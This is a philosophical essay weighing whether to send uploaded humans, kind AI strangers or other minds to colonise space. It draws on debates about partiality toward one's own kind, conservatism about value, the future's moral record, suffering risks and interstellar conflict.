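Lavazza and Vilaça proposed artificial successors as insurance against human extinction. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* raises the concern that this accepts extinction too readily when people should concentrate on preventing it. Replying to another critic in *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction* (2024), Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that even successors without feelings could be useful. They could bear witness to what humans had done, look for ways to make machines conscious, or recreate the natural processes that first led to conscious life. If the fourth ship left with the mission of creating conscious minds, its value would depend on the minds it produced, and its builders would still have to decide what those minds should care about.

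## Whether humans may prefer successors of their own kind

A person could accept that the kind strangers would do more good than the uploads and still want to send the uploads. A mother can admit that a neighbour's son sings better than hers and still go to her own son's concert. Philosophers call this partiality, giving extra weight to one's own people or kind because they are one's own. Williams defended a version of it in which loyalty to humanity counts as a real ethical reason.

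Nina Panickssery objects to AI successors solely because she prefers her own kind, a preference she thinks is hardwired by biology. She would choose a future with our actual descendants over one with more total wellbeing, though she concedes that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required biological humans. Likewise, she prefers her family to random people with similar traits, and she wouldn't sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them.

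She accepts the slow change that turned apes into humans, and would accept more of it if each generation came from the last and had its approval. She contrasts this with a planet where chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over. She might also accept uploads. If a computer accurately simulated her family and their descendants at great speed, she could perhaps be content for those descendants to resettle the world, provided everyone in between had really lived.

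Some readers thought biology was a poor defence of preferring humans. One said he had a hardwired preference for hurting people who opposed him, and worked hard to suppress it. Another answered that vengefulness undermines the other things people want, while loving your family usually doesn't. The first reader replied that favouring humans did conflict with his other goals, which included more joy and more kinds of mind. By the end, they were arguing about how much the preference interferes with other goals, which is a better question than where it came from.

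Another reader asked whether Panickssery's "kind" meant shared DNA, shared culture or an unbroken chain of descent. He added that anyone happy for her grandchildren to replace her was already a successionist of sorts, and disagreed with other successionists only about the terms. The boundary of a kind can be vague and still be real, like the boundary between childhood and adulthood. But Panickssery needs some answer before she can choose a crew, because an upload and a child from a frozen embryo would descend from her in different ways.

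Panickssery's requirement that each generation approve of the next is also stricter than it looks. One reader wrote that his 2010 self would have been horrified by the person he had become, and had fought the changes for months, but that he now endorses them completely. Similarly, a lineage could fail Panickssery's test and still turn out well by the standards of everyone alive at the end.

### Better forests

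In a 2026 essay, Rudolf Laine distinguishes two things people might mean by succession. Control successionism is the view that humans should no longer steer the future. Experiential successionism is the view that humans need no longer be the beings whose experiences make the world matter, so a universe containing only AIs could be better than ours. People can accept one view without the other. For example, if incorruptible AIs governed a crew of uploads, the uploads would have given up control, but their experiences would still be what mattered aboard. Laine thinks some government by AI could be reasonable, but he rejects the idea that humans shouldn't make choices even about their own lives, and the idea that they are dispensable.

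Laine compares the second idea to an offer to replace a forest with plastic plants and drones that would be greener and have more birdsong. If you object that real plants grow, smell nice, shelter insects and rustle in the wind, the person making the offer promises plastic plants that do all of that, only more. Laine thinks people should refuse, because nobody can list everything that is good about a forest, and whatever the list left out would disappear. The same would be true of love or happiness. He adds that attempts to name a single thing worth maximising fail in the same way. For example, by one standard definition, complexity is greatest in pure random noise.

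One reader replied that a plastic forest was obviously worse, and asked Laine to imagine a forest that was really better. Its trees would be the size of redwoods, with natural handholds and walkways between them, and some would bear peaches and others walnuts. Glowing mushrooms would light the paths, and the bears would never attack anyone. The reader would be delighted if such a forest existed somewhere, and would let it replace many poorer ones, though not every forest on Earth. He also pointed out that most American forests are already degraded, with less than one per cent of the original forest surviving on the East Coast.

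The reply shows that some replacements would be improvements. But the better forest still has trees, streams and bears, and the person judging it still loves forests. The reply therefore supports improved humans more clearly than it supports minds with none of our concerns. Laine's worry about incomplete lists is a good reason to be cautious about the kind strangers, whose builders would have to write down what to include. It applies less to the uploads, because their builders could copy things they didn't understand, including the faults.

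Laine also recommends a certain territoriality: people may pursue their goals simply because they have them, without proving that their survival is optimal. The same reader objected that this permission applies to everyone, including founders of AI companies who want to build successors and successors who want to take over. Laine could add that nobody may override other people's claims in pursuing their goals, but he would then need an account of those claims that doesn't depend on what anyone happens to want.

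### Cohen's case for keeping things

The Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen offered a more general defence of keeping what we have. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, describes a bias towards retaining what is of value, even when something of greater value could replace it. Suppose a museum can add a statue worth 5 units at no cost, or destroy a statue worth 5 to make room for one worth 10. Both choices leave it 5 units better off, so someone who cares only about the total will be indifferent. Cohen would prefer the choice that destroys nothing. His argument runs roughly as follows:

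1. A thing that is valuable in itself deserves to be cherished.
2. People who cherish a thing have some reason to regret its destruction, whatever replaces it.
3. People who care only about the amount of value have no such reason if the amount doesn't fall.
4. So people are right to have some bias towards valuable things that already exist.

Cohen thinks that someone who happily swaps a fine statue for a slightly better one has treated it as a mere container for beauty. He also recognises that a thing's special relation to us can be a more personal reason to keep it. A worn table from your grandmother's kitchen, for example, might matter to you and nobody else.

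Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, doubts that cherishing a thing always means keeping it. If you lost one of Princess Diana's dresses but acquired another just as good, you might have little to regret, even though you valued the first dress for its own sake. Cohen's principle also seems to favour keeping things nobody would try to preserve, such as a pleasant sensation when a better one is available. Nebel further objects that the principle ignores what came before. Suppose All Souls College in Oxford, one of Cohen's favourite examples, turned itself into a Christian rock record label. If the label had some value of its own, the principle would give a reason to keep the label but no reason to bring back the college.

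Other critics think nobody needs a special principle. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that people who judge acts by their results can count historical significance as part of a thing's value. A perfect replica of a medieval cathedral would then be worth less than the original, so even they would count replacing the original as a loss. But Sass allows that the reason to preserve historic things may still seem stronger than the reason to create more of them. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2022) likewise argues that Cohen's examples don't favour his view over standard ones, but offers a new example that does.

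It is also unclear how strong the bias should be. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes Cohen declining to say how much weight it should have against other considerations. The answer matters far more for a choice that could affect a whole galaxy than for a swap that gains one unit.

In any case, Cohen's principle gives little help in choosing which ship to launch. Building kind strangers and sending them to a lifeless system destroys nothing, so humanity would be as well preserved at home as before. Once a crew had settled, the principle would protect that crew, even if it was the contented minds. Nebel proposes instead that we have reason to preserve anything worth caring about for its own sake if continuing to exist is good for it, whether or not anyone cares about it. This gives an existing person a claim to go on living, but it gives nobody a reason to create a new upload,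 since Nebel accepts that coming into existence can't be better for someone than never existing.

### Why people now need others to come later

The reasons for keeping humanity going may lie in our own lives. Suppose you learn that you will live out a normal life, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, uses this case to argue that our lives depend on people who don't exist yet. He expects many of us would lose heart. A researcher whose cure would take fifty years would see little reason to start, and we might enjoy even simple pleasures less.

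The asteroid kills people, which could explain some of the horror. Scheffler therefore adds a case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no child has been born for 25 years. Nobody dies early, but he thinks the effect on us would be much the same. He contrasts this with how calmly people accept that everyone now alive will one day be dead. He concludes that, in one specific sense, humanity's survival matters more to us than our own.

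People want humanity to have a future, and a false belief that it has one wouldn't satisfy them. Scheffler imagines a drug that would convince people facing human extinction that humanity would continue. Their work would feel worthwhile again, but he thinks they would regard that feeling as mistaken.

The philosopher Mark Johnston, reviewing Scheffler's lectures for Boston Review, replied that something, such as oxygen, can be necessary for everything we care about without mattering more than those things. He also pointed out that perhaps only an imminent end would demoralise us. If a few more generations were enough to restore our sense of purpose, Scheffler's cases would give us no reason to mind what happens in a million years, let alone around other stars.

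Johnston added that mere survival would not reassure us. A future of Mafia-like families fighting across the galaxy, or of people who did nothing but appear in reality shows, would not make our present efforts worthwhile. So if Scheffler is right that we depend on later people, we need some of them to have lives worth caring about. The unfeeling machines could not meet that need, and the contented minds would probably be little comfort to someone who had spent her life fighting injustice.

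Scheffler's *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018) builds a wider case from our existing attachments. Our activities often depend on others continuing them. We love humanity, and we value songs, jokes and friendships that would end with it. We also stand in a kind of reciprocal relationship with later generations, because they give our lives value as we shape theirs. Hilary Greaves objects that much of this shows that people care about the future, but not why they should. She also finds it grotesque to dwell on how the future affects our feelings about our own lives when the happiness of quadrillions of people is at stake. Scheffler denies that this was his point, and says that our interest in future people's survival is not the only reason they matter to us.

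Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, considers a reason that doesn't depend on personal attachment, which is that humanity is valuable for its own sake. Someone who cherishes humanity has reason to sustain it but needn't want more of it, unlike someone who wants as many happy lives as possible and so has reason to fill every habitable planet. Frick locates humanity's value in capacities such as language, moral thought, art and a sense of history, and he wants humanity to flourish as well as survive.

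Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, points out that people can cherish the Great Sphinx of Giza without wanting a second one. But humans die, so humanity is more like a forest, which lasts only if new trees keep growing. Cherishing humanity therefore requires creating new people, though not enough to fill a galaxy.

### Whether humanity has to travel

A thriving human population on Earth would satisfy most of these reasons for a very long time. Astronomers expect the brightening Sun to make the planet uninhabitable in roughly a billion years. Until then, the main reason to send a ship is insurance. Suppose humans on Earth have a 10 per cent chance of dying out over some period, and each colony has a 50 per cent chance of failing. If the risks are independent, one colony cuts the chance of losing humanity to 5 per cent, a second to 2.5 per cent and a third to 1.25 per cent. Each extra ship adds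 less safety than the one before. People who only want humanity to last would therefore send a few ships, and could leave the rest of the galaxy to kind minds unlike our own.

Sending minds to other stars protects humanity from extinction only if those minds count as human. Finneron-Burns thinks uploads do not. She defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so replacing all of us with uploads would be extinction even if they could do everything we do. Her reason is that it matters to us that our own species does these things. On her definition, frozen embryos would be a better backup than uploads.

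R. Jay Wallace, also writing about Scheffler, thinks people love humanity as a species that has sustained cultural and personal meanings over its history, not just as a biological species. This view seems more favorable to uploads, but Wallace warns that nearly all meaningful human activities depend on our biological limits. A marathon, for example, means little to a runner who can't get tired. Uploads might therefore keep more of what we love if their builders gave them some of these limits, such as needing rest or needing years to learn the violin.

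Someone who loves human culture more than human bodies could accept either the uploads or a well-taught crew of AIs. The kind strangers would be harder for that person to accept. They might look after an archive of human music out of kindness to us, but they wouldn't sing any of it themselves. *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley 2024) bases the bias towards existing things on the pain of severing attachments. People on Earth might well feel that pain if human music ended everywhere, but not merely because one ship left without any.

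### A child, a nation and a race

Most people think it is fine to favour your own child, acceptable within limits to favour your own country, and wrong to favour your own race. All three preferences can feel natural to those who have them, so the strength of the feeling can't tell us which are acceptable.

Relationships explain part of the difference between favouring family or fellow citizens and favouring one's own race. A daughter depends on her father, and they share a history. Most citizens of a country are strangers, but they pay for one another's schools and live under laws they make together. A white Norwegian and a white New Zealander may have no connection except a resemblance. Limits on favouritism explain some of the rest. A father may read bedtime stories only to his daughter, but if he marks her exam he must not raise her grade. A government may build hospitals for its own citizens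 first, but it must not seize a neighbour's farmland to feed them.

Humanity falls between the country and the race. Billions of humans will never meet, but they share a planet, a long history and many of the same dangers. But builders have no relationship with any of the four crews before making them. Panickssery could answer that descent is a relationship, and that a woman may care about grandchildren who haven't been born. This is convincing for grandchildren but less so for distant descendants. A descendant thirty generations from now would have about a billion places for ancestors in our generation of her family tree, and any one of us would fill very few of them.

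Suppose that a racist billionaire spends his own money on a ship carrying uploads of white people only. The destination is lifeless, so he takes nothing from anyone there. He may say that other races are welcome to send their own ships. Most people would still condemn him. A rule against harming outsiders doesn't explain why, and neither does a rule that everyone may favour their own. Part of the explanation is that he treats the volunteers he turned away as inferior. Another part is that race makes no difference to anything valuable in the lives of the crew, who as uploads don't have skin.

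A preference for human values can pass this test, because it concerns what the crew will do and feel. We can check whether someone's preference does pass by offering her a choice between the uploads and a crew of AIs that have the same loves, jokes and loyalties and differ only in origin. She is partial to a way of life if she would happily send either crew. But if she refuses the AIs solely because they didn't come from human brains, her preference is much closer to the billionaire's, unless the uploads are copies of particular people she knows.

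### What partiality could justify at launch

In the earlier comparison with Shiller's argument, a ship could carry either 1,000 uploads whose lives were worth 60 units each or 1,000 kind strangers whose lives were worth 80 each. Builders who are partial to their own kind could favour the uploads in two ways. They could multiply the uploads' wellbeing by a weight, and any weight above 80 ÷ 60, or about 1.33, would be enough however large the crews were. Or they could give the uploads a fixed bonus for continuing something the builders love, in which case the result would depend on crew size. A bonus of 50,000 units would outweigh the strangers' lead of 20,000 with crews of 1,000, but not their lead of 200,000 with crews of 10,000.

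Cohen and Frick's reasons seem to fit a fixed bonus better, because they are reasons to keep a valuable thing, not to make more of it. So partiality of this kind is most persuasive for a small first colony and least persuasive for a fleet that would fill the galaxy. One of Panickssery's readers made a similar point about distance, after another proposed giving people with ordinary attachments everything within a billion light years and impartial maximisers the rest. The first reader asked whether people with ordinary attachments cared about anything outside the solar system.

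In one respect, partiality is easier to defend here than in daily life. A mother on a sinking boat who saves her son may leave another child to drown, but builders who send the uploads leave no stranger with a complaint, because the strangers they could have sent instead never exist. An impartial critic will answer that the future can be worse without anyone having a complaint, as it would be if we chose policies that led to a hotter world with different people in it. Those who agree about the hotter world have to count the strangers' extra 20,000 units as a loss, and can only argue that their own kind matters enough to justify it.

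Volunteers for uploading would strengthen the case for preferring human successors if uploading carried a person over into the copy. The builders would then be deciding whether people they knew could make the journey, and refusing would disappoint someone who already exists. If uploading only produced a copy, the volunteer would stay behind and the crew would be new minds, much like the strangers.

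At most, partiality makes it permissible to send the uploads. It doesn't make sending them a duty or support the claim that human goodness improves the universe. A kind stranger with the same power could use the same reasoning to send a ship of kind strangers. Handfield expects partiality and impartial reasons to conflict severely on Earth. He argues that the main reasons for prolonging our species will be the attachments of its last few generations, and that impartial reasons will eventually favour letting it end. The conflict is much milder for builders who send one ship to an empty system, because they can launch the uploads without asking anyone else to disappear.

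### What people judge

Jan Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, writes that most humans want their children to inherit the future, and that the main ways to bring about succession against their wishes are force and trickery. He cites no survey for the first claim. One of Panickssery's readers thought it highly likely that a majority opposed replacement by AI in the foreseeable future, while another guessed that views were so varied that no outcome would satisfy more than half of humanity.

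In experiments published in 2019, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested attitudes to extinction among about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. They adapted Parfit's comparison, asking participants to rank no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked extinction worst. The researchers then asked whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying, or between 80 per cent and everyone dying. Only about 23 per cent gave Parfit's answer, that the step to extinction was greater.

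Other groups saw altered versions. When the victims were zebras, or when the catastrophe made people infertile without killing them, a little under half thought the final step was greater. The share also rose when the researchers drew attention to long-term consequences. It reached about 77 per cent when they said that if humanity survived, its future would be better than today in every way.

The infertility version resembles Scheffler's second case. Participants answering a short question may not imagine what twenty-five years without births would be like, so they may not react as he expects. If they all did, we might expect a clear majority to regard the end of all births as the greater loss. The utopia version suggests that many people care about how good the future would be, not just whether it includes humans, which Frick's view would lead us to expect.

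None of these versions included successors, so the results don't show whether people would rather send uploads or kind strangers. A better experiment would hold everything else fixed and vary how well the strangers lived. If the uploads' lives were worth 60 units, and someone switched to the strangers only when the strangers' lives were worth 120, she would be giving her own kind double weight. The researchers could then replace the uploads with AIs that had human values, to see whether she was favouring those values or only human origin.

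Such an experiment would measure partiality without showing that it was right, since majorities can be wrong, as they were when they approved of slavery. Moral realists would need a reason to think that participants were detecting a truth about value, because natural selection would have favoured a preference for one's own kind whether or not it was correct. Antirealists could treat the answers as evidence of human standards, but answers that change with the wording of a question are poor evidence of what people would think after reflection. Surveys are more useful for deciding what public money should pay for. If most taxpayers wanted human travellers, the government would need a strong reason to send anyone else, even if the taxpayers were only favouring their own kind.

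## Whether spreading human values would do more good than harm

Strangers who are never built cannot complain about a launch of uploads, but the beings whom the uploads later meet or create might have plenty to complain about. People who call human values a gift to the universe assume that those who hold them would do more good than harm wherever they settled. The evidence for this assumption comes from what humans have done on Earth and from arguments about what they would do with far more power.

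### The human moral record

Over the past few centuries, people have made slavery illegal almost everywhere, written human rights into law and reduced discrimination by race and sex. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz see this as concern widening from the family to the nation and then to all humans, and think animals may be next. They admit they have more good examples than hard data. They also argue that most of what humans want for others is friendly, since societies ban hurting people but not helping them. That is generally true, although an 1850 US law allowed people to be imprisoned for helping someone escape from slavery.

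The past few centuries also brought the height of the Atlantic slave trade, two world wars and factory farming. For every person alive, there are three or four farmed land animals and about 13 farmed fish. According to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, 93 per cent of farmed animals live on factory farms, in conditions that probably make their lives not worth living. Meat consumption per head has risen for more than fifty years, although most people say they care about farm animals. Despite moral progress, the total suffering that humans cause has grown since 1921.

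Little of this comes from cruelty. Slave owners mainly wanted cheap labour, and people who buy chicken want to eat it, not to hurt a bird. In *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, the philosopher Joseph Gottlieb (2023) therefore expects technology to help. If meat grown from cells becomes good and cheap enough, people could eat meat without making animals suffer. A digital crew would not need meat, but Gottlieb adds that human settlers would have a special reason to develop cell-grown meat, because raising cows and pigs in a space colony is impractical.

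But even if uploads left the farms behind, they could still bring the habit of letting weaker minds suffer when it is convenient. If they needed ten thousand workers to mine an asteroid, they could copy one of their own members, or design simpler minds that work faster when they are afraid. Remembering the campaign against slavery would give them a reason not to do this, but the people who built factory farms remembered it too. They would probably feel the least sympathy for the simplest and strangest workers. The kind strangers pose less of this risk.

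### How many lives are at stake

The best-known case for settling space rests on its size. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom estimates how many lives humanity loses by delaying settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, a large group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly 10¹³ stars. With advanced technology, each star might power 10⁴² computing operations a second, and a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer. Each star could then run 10²⁵ human minds at once, and the supercluster 10³⁸. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives, which Bostrom converts to about 10²⁹ a second. Even without digital minds, if each star supported only ten billion biological humans, each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion lives.

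Bostrom concludes that safety matters much more than speed, even though these figures seem to be a reason to hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years wastes at most about one per cent of the time available. Lowering the risk of never settling space by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of more than ten million years. On this reasoning, builders can reasonably spend centuries getting a crew right, provided that the wait doesn't itself endanger humanity.

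Bostrom assumes that the lives would be worth living, which he calls a weak assumption. People commonly think that most lives today are worth living, he argues, and a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could surely provide decent conditions. But it might not do so, just as farmers today could give their hens much better lives and mostly don't. The estimate of 10³⁸ would be just as large if all those minds were miserable. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* compares preventing extinction to buying more lottery tickets over the possible futures, which doesn't make the prizes any better.

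### Why good aims might outweigh bad ones

Brauner and Grosse-Holz try to estimate whether spreading to other planets would be good on average. They first imagine today's world, with its humans, farms and wildlife, copied across many planets, and find that the answer depends on how much animals count. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a honeybee's has about one million. If minds count in proportion to their number of neurons, one person counts as much as 86,000 bees. If they count in proportion to the square root of that number, one person counts as much as roughly 293 bees. Their model gives a positive total under the first rule and a negative total under the second, where the suffering of wild animals outweighs human happiness. Other uncertain assumptions in the model could also reverse the result.

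They put more trust in a general argument about what future agents will want:

1. Future agents will have powerful tools for bringing about what they want, including what they want for others.
2. Their wishes for others will probably overlap with what we would want on reflection, or concern things we don't mind either way. They will seldom be the opposite of ours.
3. So future agents will spend far more on creating what we value than on creating what we would hate.
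4. Deliberate effort will matter more than side effects.
5. So settling space will probably do more good than harm, unless suffering counts for much more than happiness.

The second premise is plausible because value systems are rarely exact opposites. An AI that wants only paperclips has no objection to happy people, just as people have no objection to paperclips. Some humans are sadistic or vengeful, but they are a minority, and others restrain them.

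The fourth premise is harder to accept given how humans treat farm animals. Brauner and Grosse-Holz allow that future agents might create vast numbers of sentient "tools" (minds built to do a job) and not care how they feel. They hope such minds would suffer less than animals. Evolution may have made pain stronger than pleasure, because a single injury can end an animal's chances of reproducing and no single meal can do as much good. Designers need not copy this, and even slight concern for the tools could prevent most of their suffering. But people who breed chickens for rapid growth don't want to cause pain either, and the birds may still spend their last two weeks in pain because their joints can't carry their weight. Designers who selected digital workers only for output could likewise cause suffering without intending to.

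Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that the chance to let wiser descendants decide whether to spread adds little to the case for humanity's survival. Descendants good enough to stay home for moral reasons would probably have settled space well anyway, while cruel or indifferent ones would go regardless. In one of their models, the value of the future is 90 per cent likely to lie between −0.9 and 0.9, and the option of stopping adds only 0.07.

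### Three objections to the optimistic case

Critics of this argument object to its method of adding happiness and subtracting suffering. This method would rank a world of ten billion people with wonderful lives and no pain below a world with a hundred billion people in constant agony, as long as the second world also had enough people whose lives were barely worth living. Some people find this so hard to believe that they conclude no amount of mild pleasure can make up for agony. That view is also hard to accept, because it implies that a single life of agony could outweigh any number of barely good lives. Gottlieb notes that philosophers have proved that every theory of how to compare populations conflicts with some compelling intuition.

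The critics also argue that good futures are harder to achieve than bad ones. If the components of value multiply together, a future must have all of them to be good, whereas intense pain is enough to make it terrible. This fragility of value may be a reason for humans to expect less from settling space, although people usually cite it as a reason to keep the future under human control.

A further objection is that our descendants' approval of expansion would be poor evidence that it was good. Groups that dislike multiplying leave fewer descendants, so the people who spread through the galaxy will tend to favour doing so. This resembles Street's argument that evolution would have led us to value our own survival whether or not it was valuable. The objection weakens Brauner and Grosse-Holz's hope that further reflection will improve future values, but does not refute it, because people shaped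 by the same pressures have sometimes decided, on reflection, to have no children.

### Wild animals, real and simulated

In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Brian Tomasik (2011), who writes about reducing suffering, estimates about a 70 per cent chance that if humans or their descendants settle space, they will cause more suffering than they prevent. The estimate leaves out happiness, so someone could accept it and still support settlement if she thought the happiness would be great enough.

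One of Tomasik's worries is that settlers will take wildlife with them. Many small animals produce huge numbers of young, nearly all of which soon die of hunger, disease or predators. Making another planet fit for animals could reproduce this there. He points out that the work would take at least thousands of years, so digital minds would probably spread first.

Digital settlers might still create animals. In a later essay, Tomasik (2014) suggests that people who missed the Earth might build virtual forests and give the creatures in them lifelike digital brains to make them realistic. Scientists might simulate evolution to study it, and players of advanced games might fight monsters that could feel pain. This suffering would come from love of nature, curiosity and play, which are among the more attractive human values, and uploads would bring all three with them. The kind strangers would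 have less reason to recreate a forest from Earth, and if they did, they would notice that the animals in it were suffering.

Even a one-in-a-million chance of settlers spreading Earth-like wildlife to a million planets would add about one Earth's worth of wild animal suffering on average. Settlers might also relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere, which Brauner and Grosse-Holz count in favour of human survival. Tomasik doubts that they would relieve much of it. Nobody has found any alien animals to rescue, environmentalists might object to interfering with them, and settlers would still use most of their energy to run minds of their own.

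If humans stay home, someone else may settle the region instead. In Tomasik's example, settlers with human values cause half a unit of suffering and aliens cause one, so human settlement causes less suffering if the chance that aliens would otherwise come is above 50 per cent. But humans might lose control of their own settlements. If there is an even chance that something as bad as the aliens takes over, the expected harm of human settlement rises to 0.75 units, and the chance of aliens must be above 75 per cent for human settlement to cause less suffering. Riché estimates that others would take at least 84 per cent of the space. If that fraction is treated as the chance of aliens, it narrowly favours human settlement, but an estimate of 50 per cent would be too low.

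Tomasik advises people who share his worries not to fight the supporters of settlement, because he thinks they would almost certainly lose. He proposes that they instead accept expansion in return for safeguards, such as agreements not to spread wildlife or run simulations full of suffering. This bargain would help even if his 70 per cent estimate is wrong, since people who expect a happy galaxy have no reason to want suffering in it.

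### War between colonies

Torres, who also classified views on extinction, has argued that settlement would lead to endless conflict. Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) quotes Torres's advice about colonising space: "the longer the delay, the better". The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Settlers on many worlds would become many species, with different cultures, religions and politics.
2. They would live too far apart for any government to keep the peace among them.
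3. Without such a government, groups able to destroy one another live in constant fear, and some attack first.
4. So settling space would cause war and suffering on an enormous scale.

Torres takes the third premise from the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes thought that people escape mutual fear by submitting to a ruler strong enough to enforce the law, whom he called Leviathan. In an essay for Nautilus, Torres asks whether future species could set up a cosmic Leviathan. Distance makes this difficult. Gottlieb cites an estimate, based on historical empires, that a government can control only places that a message can reach within about three months. A message to Proxima Centauri would take about 17 times that long.

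The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019) that war between stars makes little sense. An army would take decades to arrive, and the defenders could destroy whatever it had come to steal. Billions of other stars would have similar resources and nobody guarding them. Ćirković also rejects Torres's idea of weapons that could destroy a galaxy. Pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take the entire mass-energy of more than 3,000 stars like the Sun, and no known process could supply it.

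This is a strong reply to fears of plunder, but Torres worries more about attacks motivated by fear, in which the attackers would not need to bring anything home. A projectile fired from ten light years away at 90 per cent of light speed would take 11.1 years to arrive. Light from the launch would take ten years, so the defenders would have at most 1.1 years' warning. But an attacker would have to act on ten-year-old news and be confident of destroying everyone who might retaliate.

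Ćirković also argues that natural selection produced aggression, so minds that no longer evolve that way should lose it. He cites the uploads in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, who can copy themselves easily and have little to compete for. But the first uploads would be copies of brains that natural selection had already shaped, and they would keep those brains' fears and loyalties. Having plenty for everyone would remove some reasons to fight, though rich people on Earth still quarrel over status and religion. His argument is stronger for the kind strangers, because their builders could leave aggression out.

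Ćirković's other main objection is that if diversity inevitably leads to war, Torres's reasoning would also justify suppressing it on Earth. New technology will probably make people on Earth more diverse too, and they live much closer to their enemies. Ćirković finds this conclusion repugnant, and adds that history's worst atrocities came from attempts to impose uniformity. Torres could reply that diversity on Earth is less dangerous because governments can police it, but that would not explain why people there should give up the freedom to differ.

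Ćirković thinks staying home is dangerous too. If civilisations attack whoever they can, humans confined to one planet would be an easy target for any aliens who had spread. This danger matters only if such aliens would arrive soon. On Hanson and colleagues' estimates, humans would not meet any for hundreds of millions of years, which leaves plenty of time to wait before settling elsewhere.

### Nine good settlements and one bad one

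Gottlieb thinks people should compare these dangers with what would happen without settlement. The political scientist Daniel Deudney, for example, warns that settlers could use asteroid-deflection technology to aim asteroids at Earth. Gottlieb accepts the danger, but points out that bases across the solar system could also intercept natural asteroids sooner. He weighs such gains and losses using two ratios, the amount of good a person expects for each unit of bad and the amount she thinks it takes to make up for that unit.

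Suppose humans start ten settlements of equal size. Nine turn out well, each with a value of 1, and the tenth turns out badly, with a value of −*x*. The total is 9 − *x*, which is positive only if *x* is below 9. If suffering gets *w* times the weight of happiness, the total becomes 9 − *wx*, which is positive only if *x* is below 9 ÷ *w*. The last column gives the total when *x* is 4.

| Weight on suffering (*w*) | Total is positive if *x* is below | Total if *x* = 4 |
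|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | −3 |
| 9 | 1 | −27 |

Two people can agree that nine settlements will go well and that *x* will be 4, and still disagree about whether to go. Someone who gives suffering double weight will be narrowly in favour, while someone who gives it triple weight will be against. More research into space travel would not settle their disagreement. Nor would founding more settlements in the same proportions, which would make each person's total larger without changing its sign.

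Gottlieb borrows a test for finding how much weight a person gives suffering relative to happiness. Suppose you could create a world in which 100 people suffer extremely and everyone else lives in a kind and intelligent utopia. How many people would the utopia need before you would create that world? Someone who answers 200 seems to give suffering double weight, and someone who answers a million seems to give it 10,000 times the weight. But the test doesn't separate the weight a person gives suffering from how intense she thinks it is. She might answer a million because she thinks extreme suffering is far more intense than any happiness. In the example of the settlements, that belief would raise *x* and leave *w* at 1.

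Some people would refuse to spread human values if doing so caused terrible suffering, however many good lives it also created. Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" describes a joyful city that depends on the misery of one child locked in a dark room. Reducing Suffering's *Omelas and Space Colonization* argues that people who think Omelas should not exist ought to reconsider their support for settling space, since almost any realistic future would be worse. This is persuasive if they object to the child's suffering itself. But many readers object mainly because the citizens knowingly benefit from that suffering, and a settlement that caused suffering by accident would not involve the same wrong.

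Caution can also change the answer, even if suffering gets no extra weight. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* that people may give worse outcomes more influence than their probability alone would, and that this can favour extinction. Suppose all ten settlements come from copies of one crew and share its faults, with a 90 per cent chance of a total of 10 and a 10 per cent chance of −40. The average is still 5. A cautious person who treats the bad outcome as though it had a 25 per cent chance gets 7.5 − 10, or −2.5. If exactly nine settlements were certain to go well, the total would always be 5 and her caution would make no difference. This is a reason to avoid filling the galaxy with copies of a single crew.

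The estimates of *x* may be far too low. In *Risks of space colonization*, Kovic (2021) argues that some of the risks could produce orders of magnitude more harm than all the good humanity might achieve. If *x* were 1,000, settlement would need more than 1,000 successes for each failure, even with equal weights. Kovic concludes that people should make settlement as safe as possible, but have made almost no recent progress on rules for doing so. Choosing the crew well is part of this. Raising the share of good settlements from 90 to 95 per cent would raise the limit on *x* from 9 to 19.

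If pressed, Gottlieb says that humans should settle space, but he is not confident about it. In one of Kovic's scenarios, ten billion people live on Earth much as they do now, two billion on Venus have chronic breathing problems, and half a million on Mars are even worse off. Gottlieb's answer requires him to prefer this to people living only on Earth, as long as the settlers' lives are worth living. Someone who holds the intuition of neutrality would see no gain in adding those lives. If the lives on Venus were slightly worse than no life at all, Gottlieb would have to weigh them against any good the settlements did elsewhere.

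### Seeding planets with microbes

Some people would rather send mindless life, which could not start wars or build factory farms. Tomasik describes a 2009 proposal by the chemist Michael Mautner to seed other star systems with microbes. Mautner values life for its own sake because of its complex, self-copying chemistry, and wants to maximise the total amount of it over time, measured in kilogram-years. A tonne of bacteria that lasts five years counts for 5,000 kilogram-years, slightly more than a 60-kilogram person who lives for 80 years. Mautner adds that the quality of life matters, and that we may particularly want more conscious life.

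He supports the proposal by observing that all organisms act as though their purpose were to survive and reproduce. Tomasik answers, much as Sidgwick would have, that what living things tend to do doesn't determine what people should aim for. Gottlieb would go further and deny that microbes matter in themselves, because nothing can go well or badly for a being that has no experiences. On his view, a planet of bacteria would have no more value in itself than the unfeeling machines.

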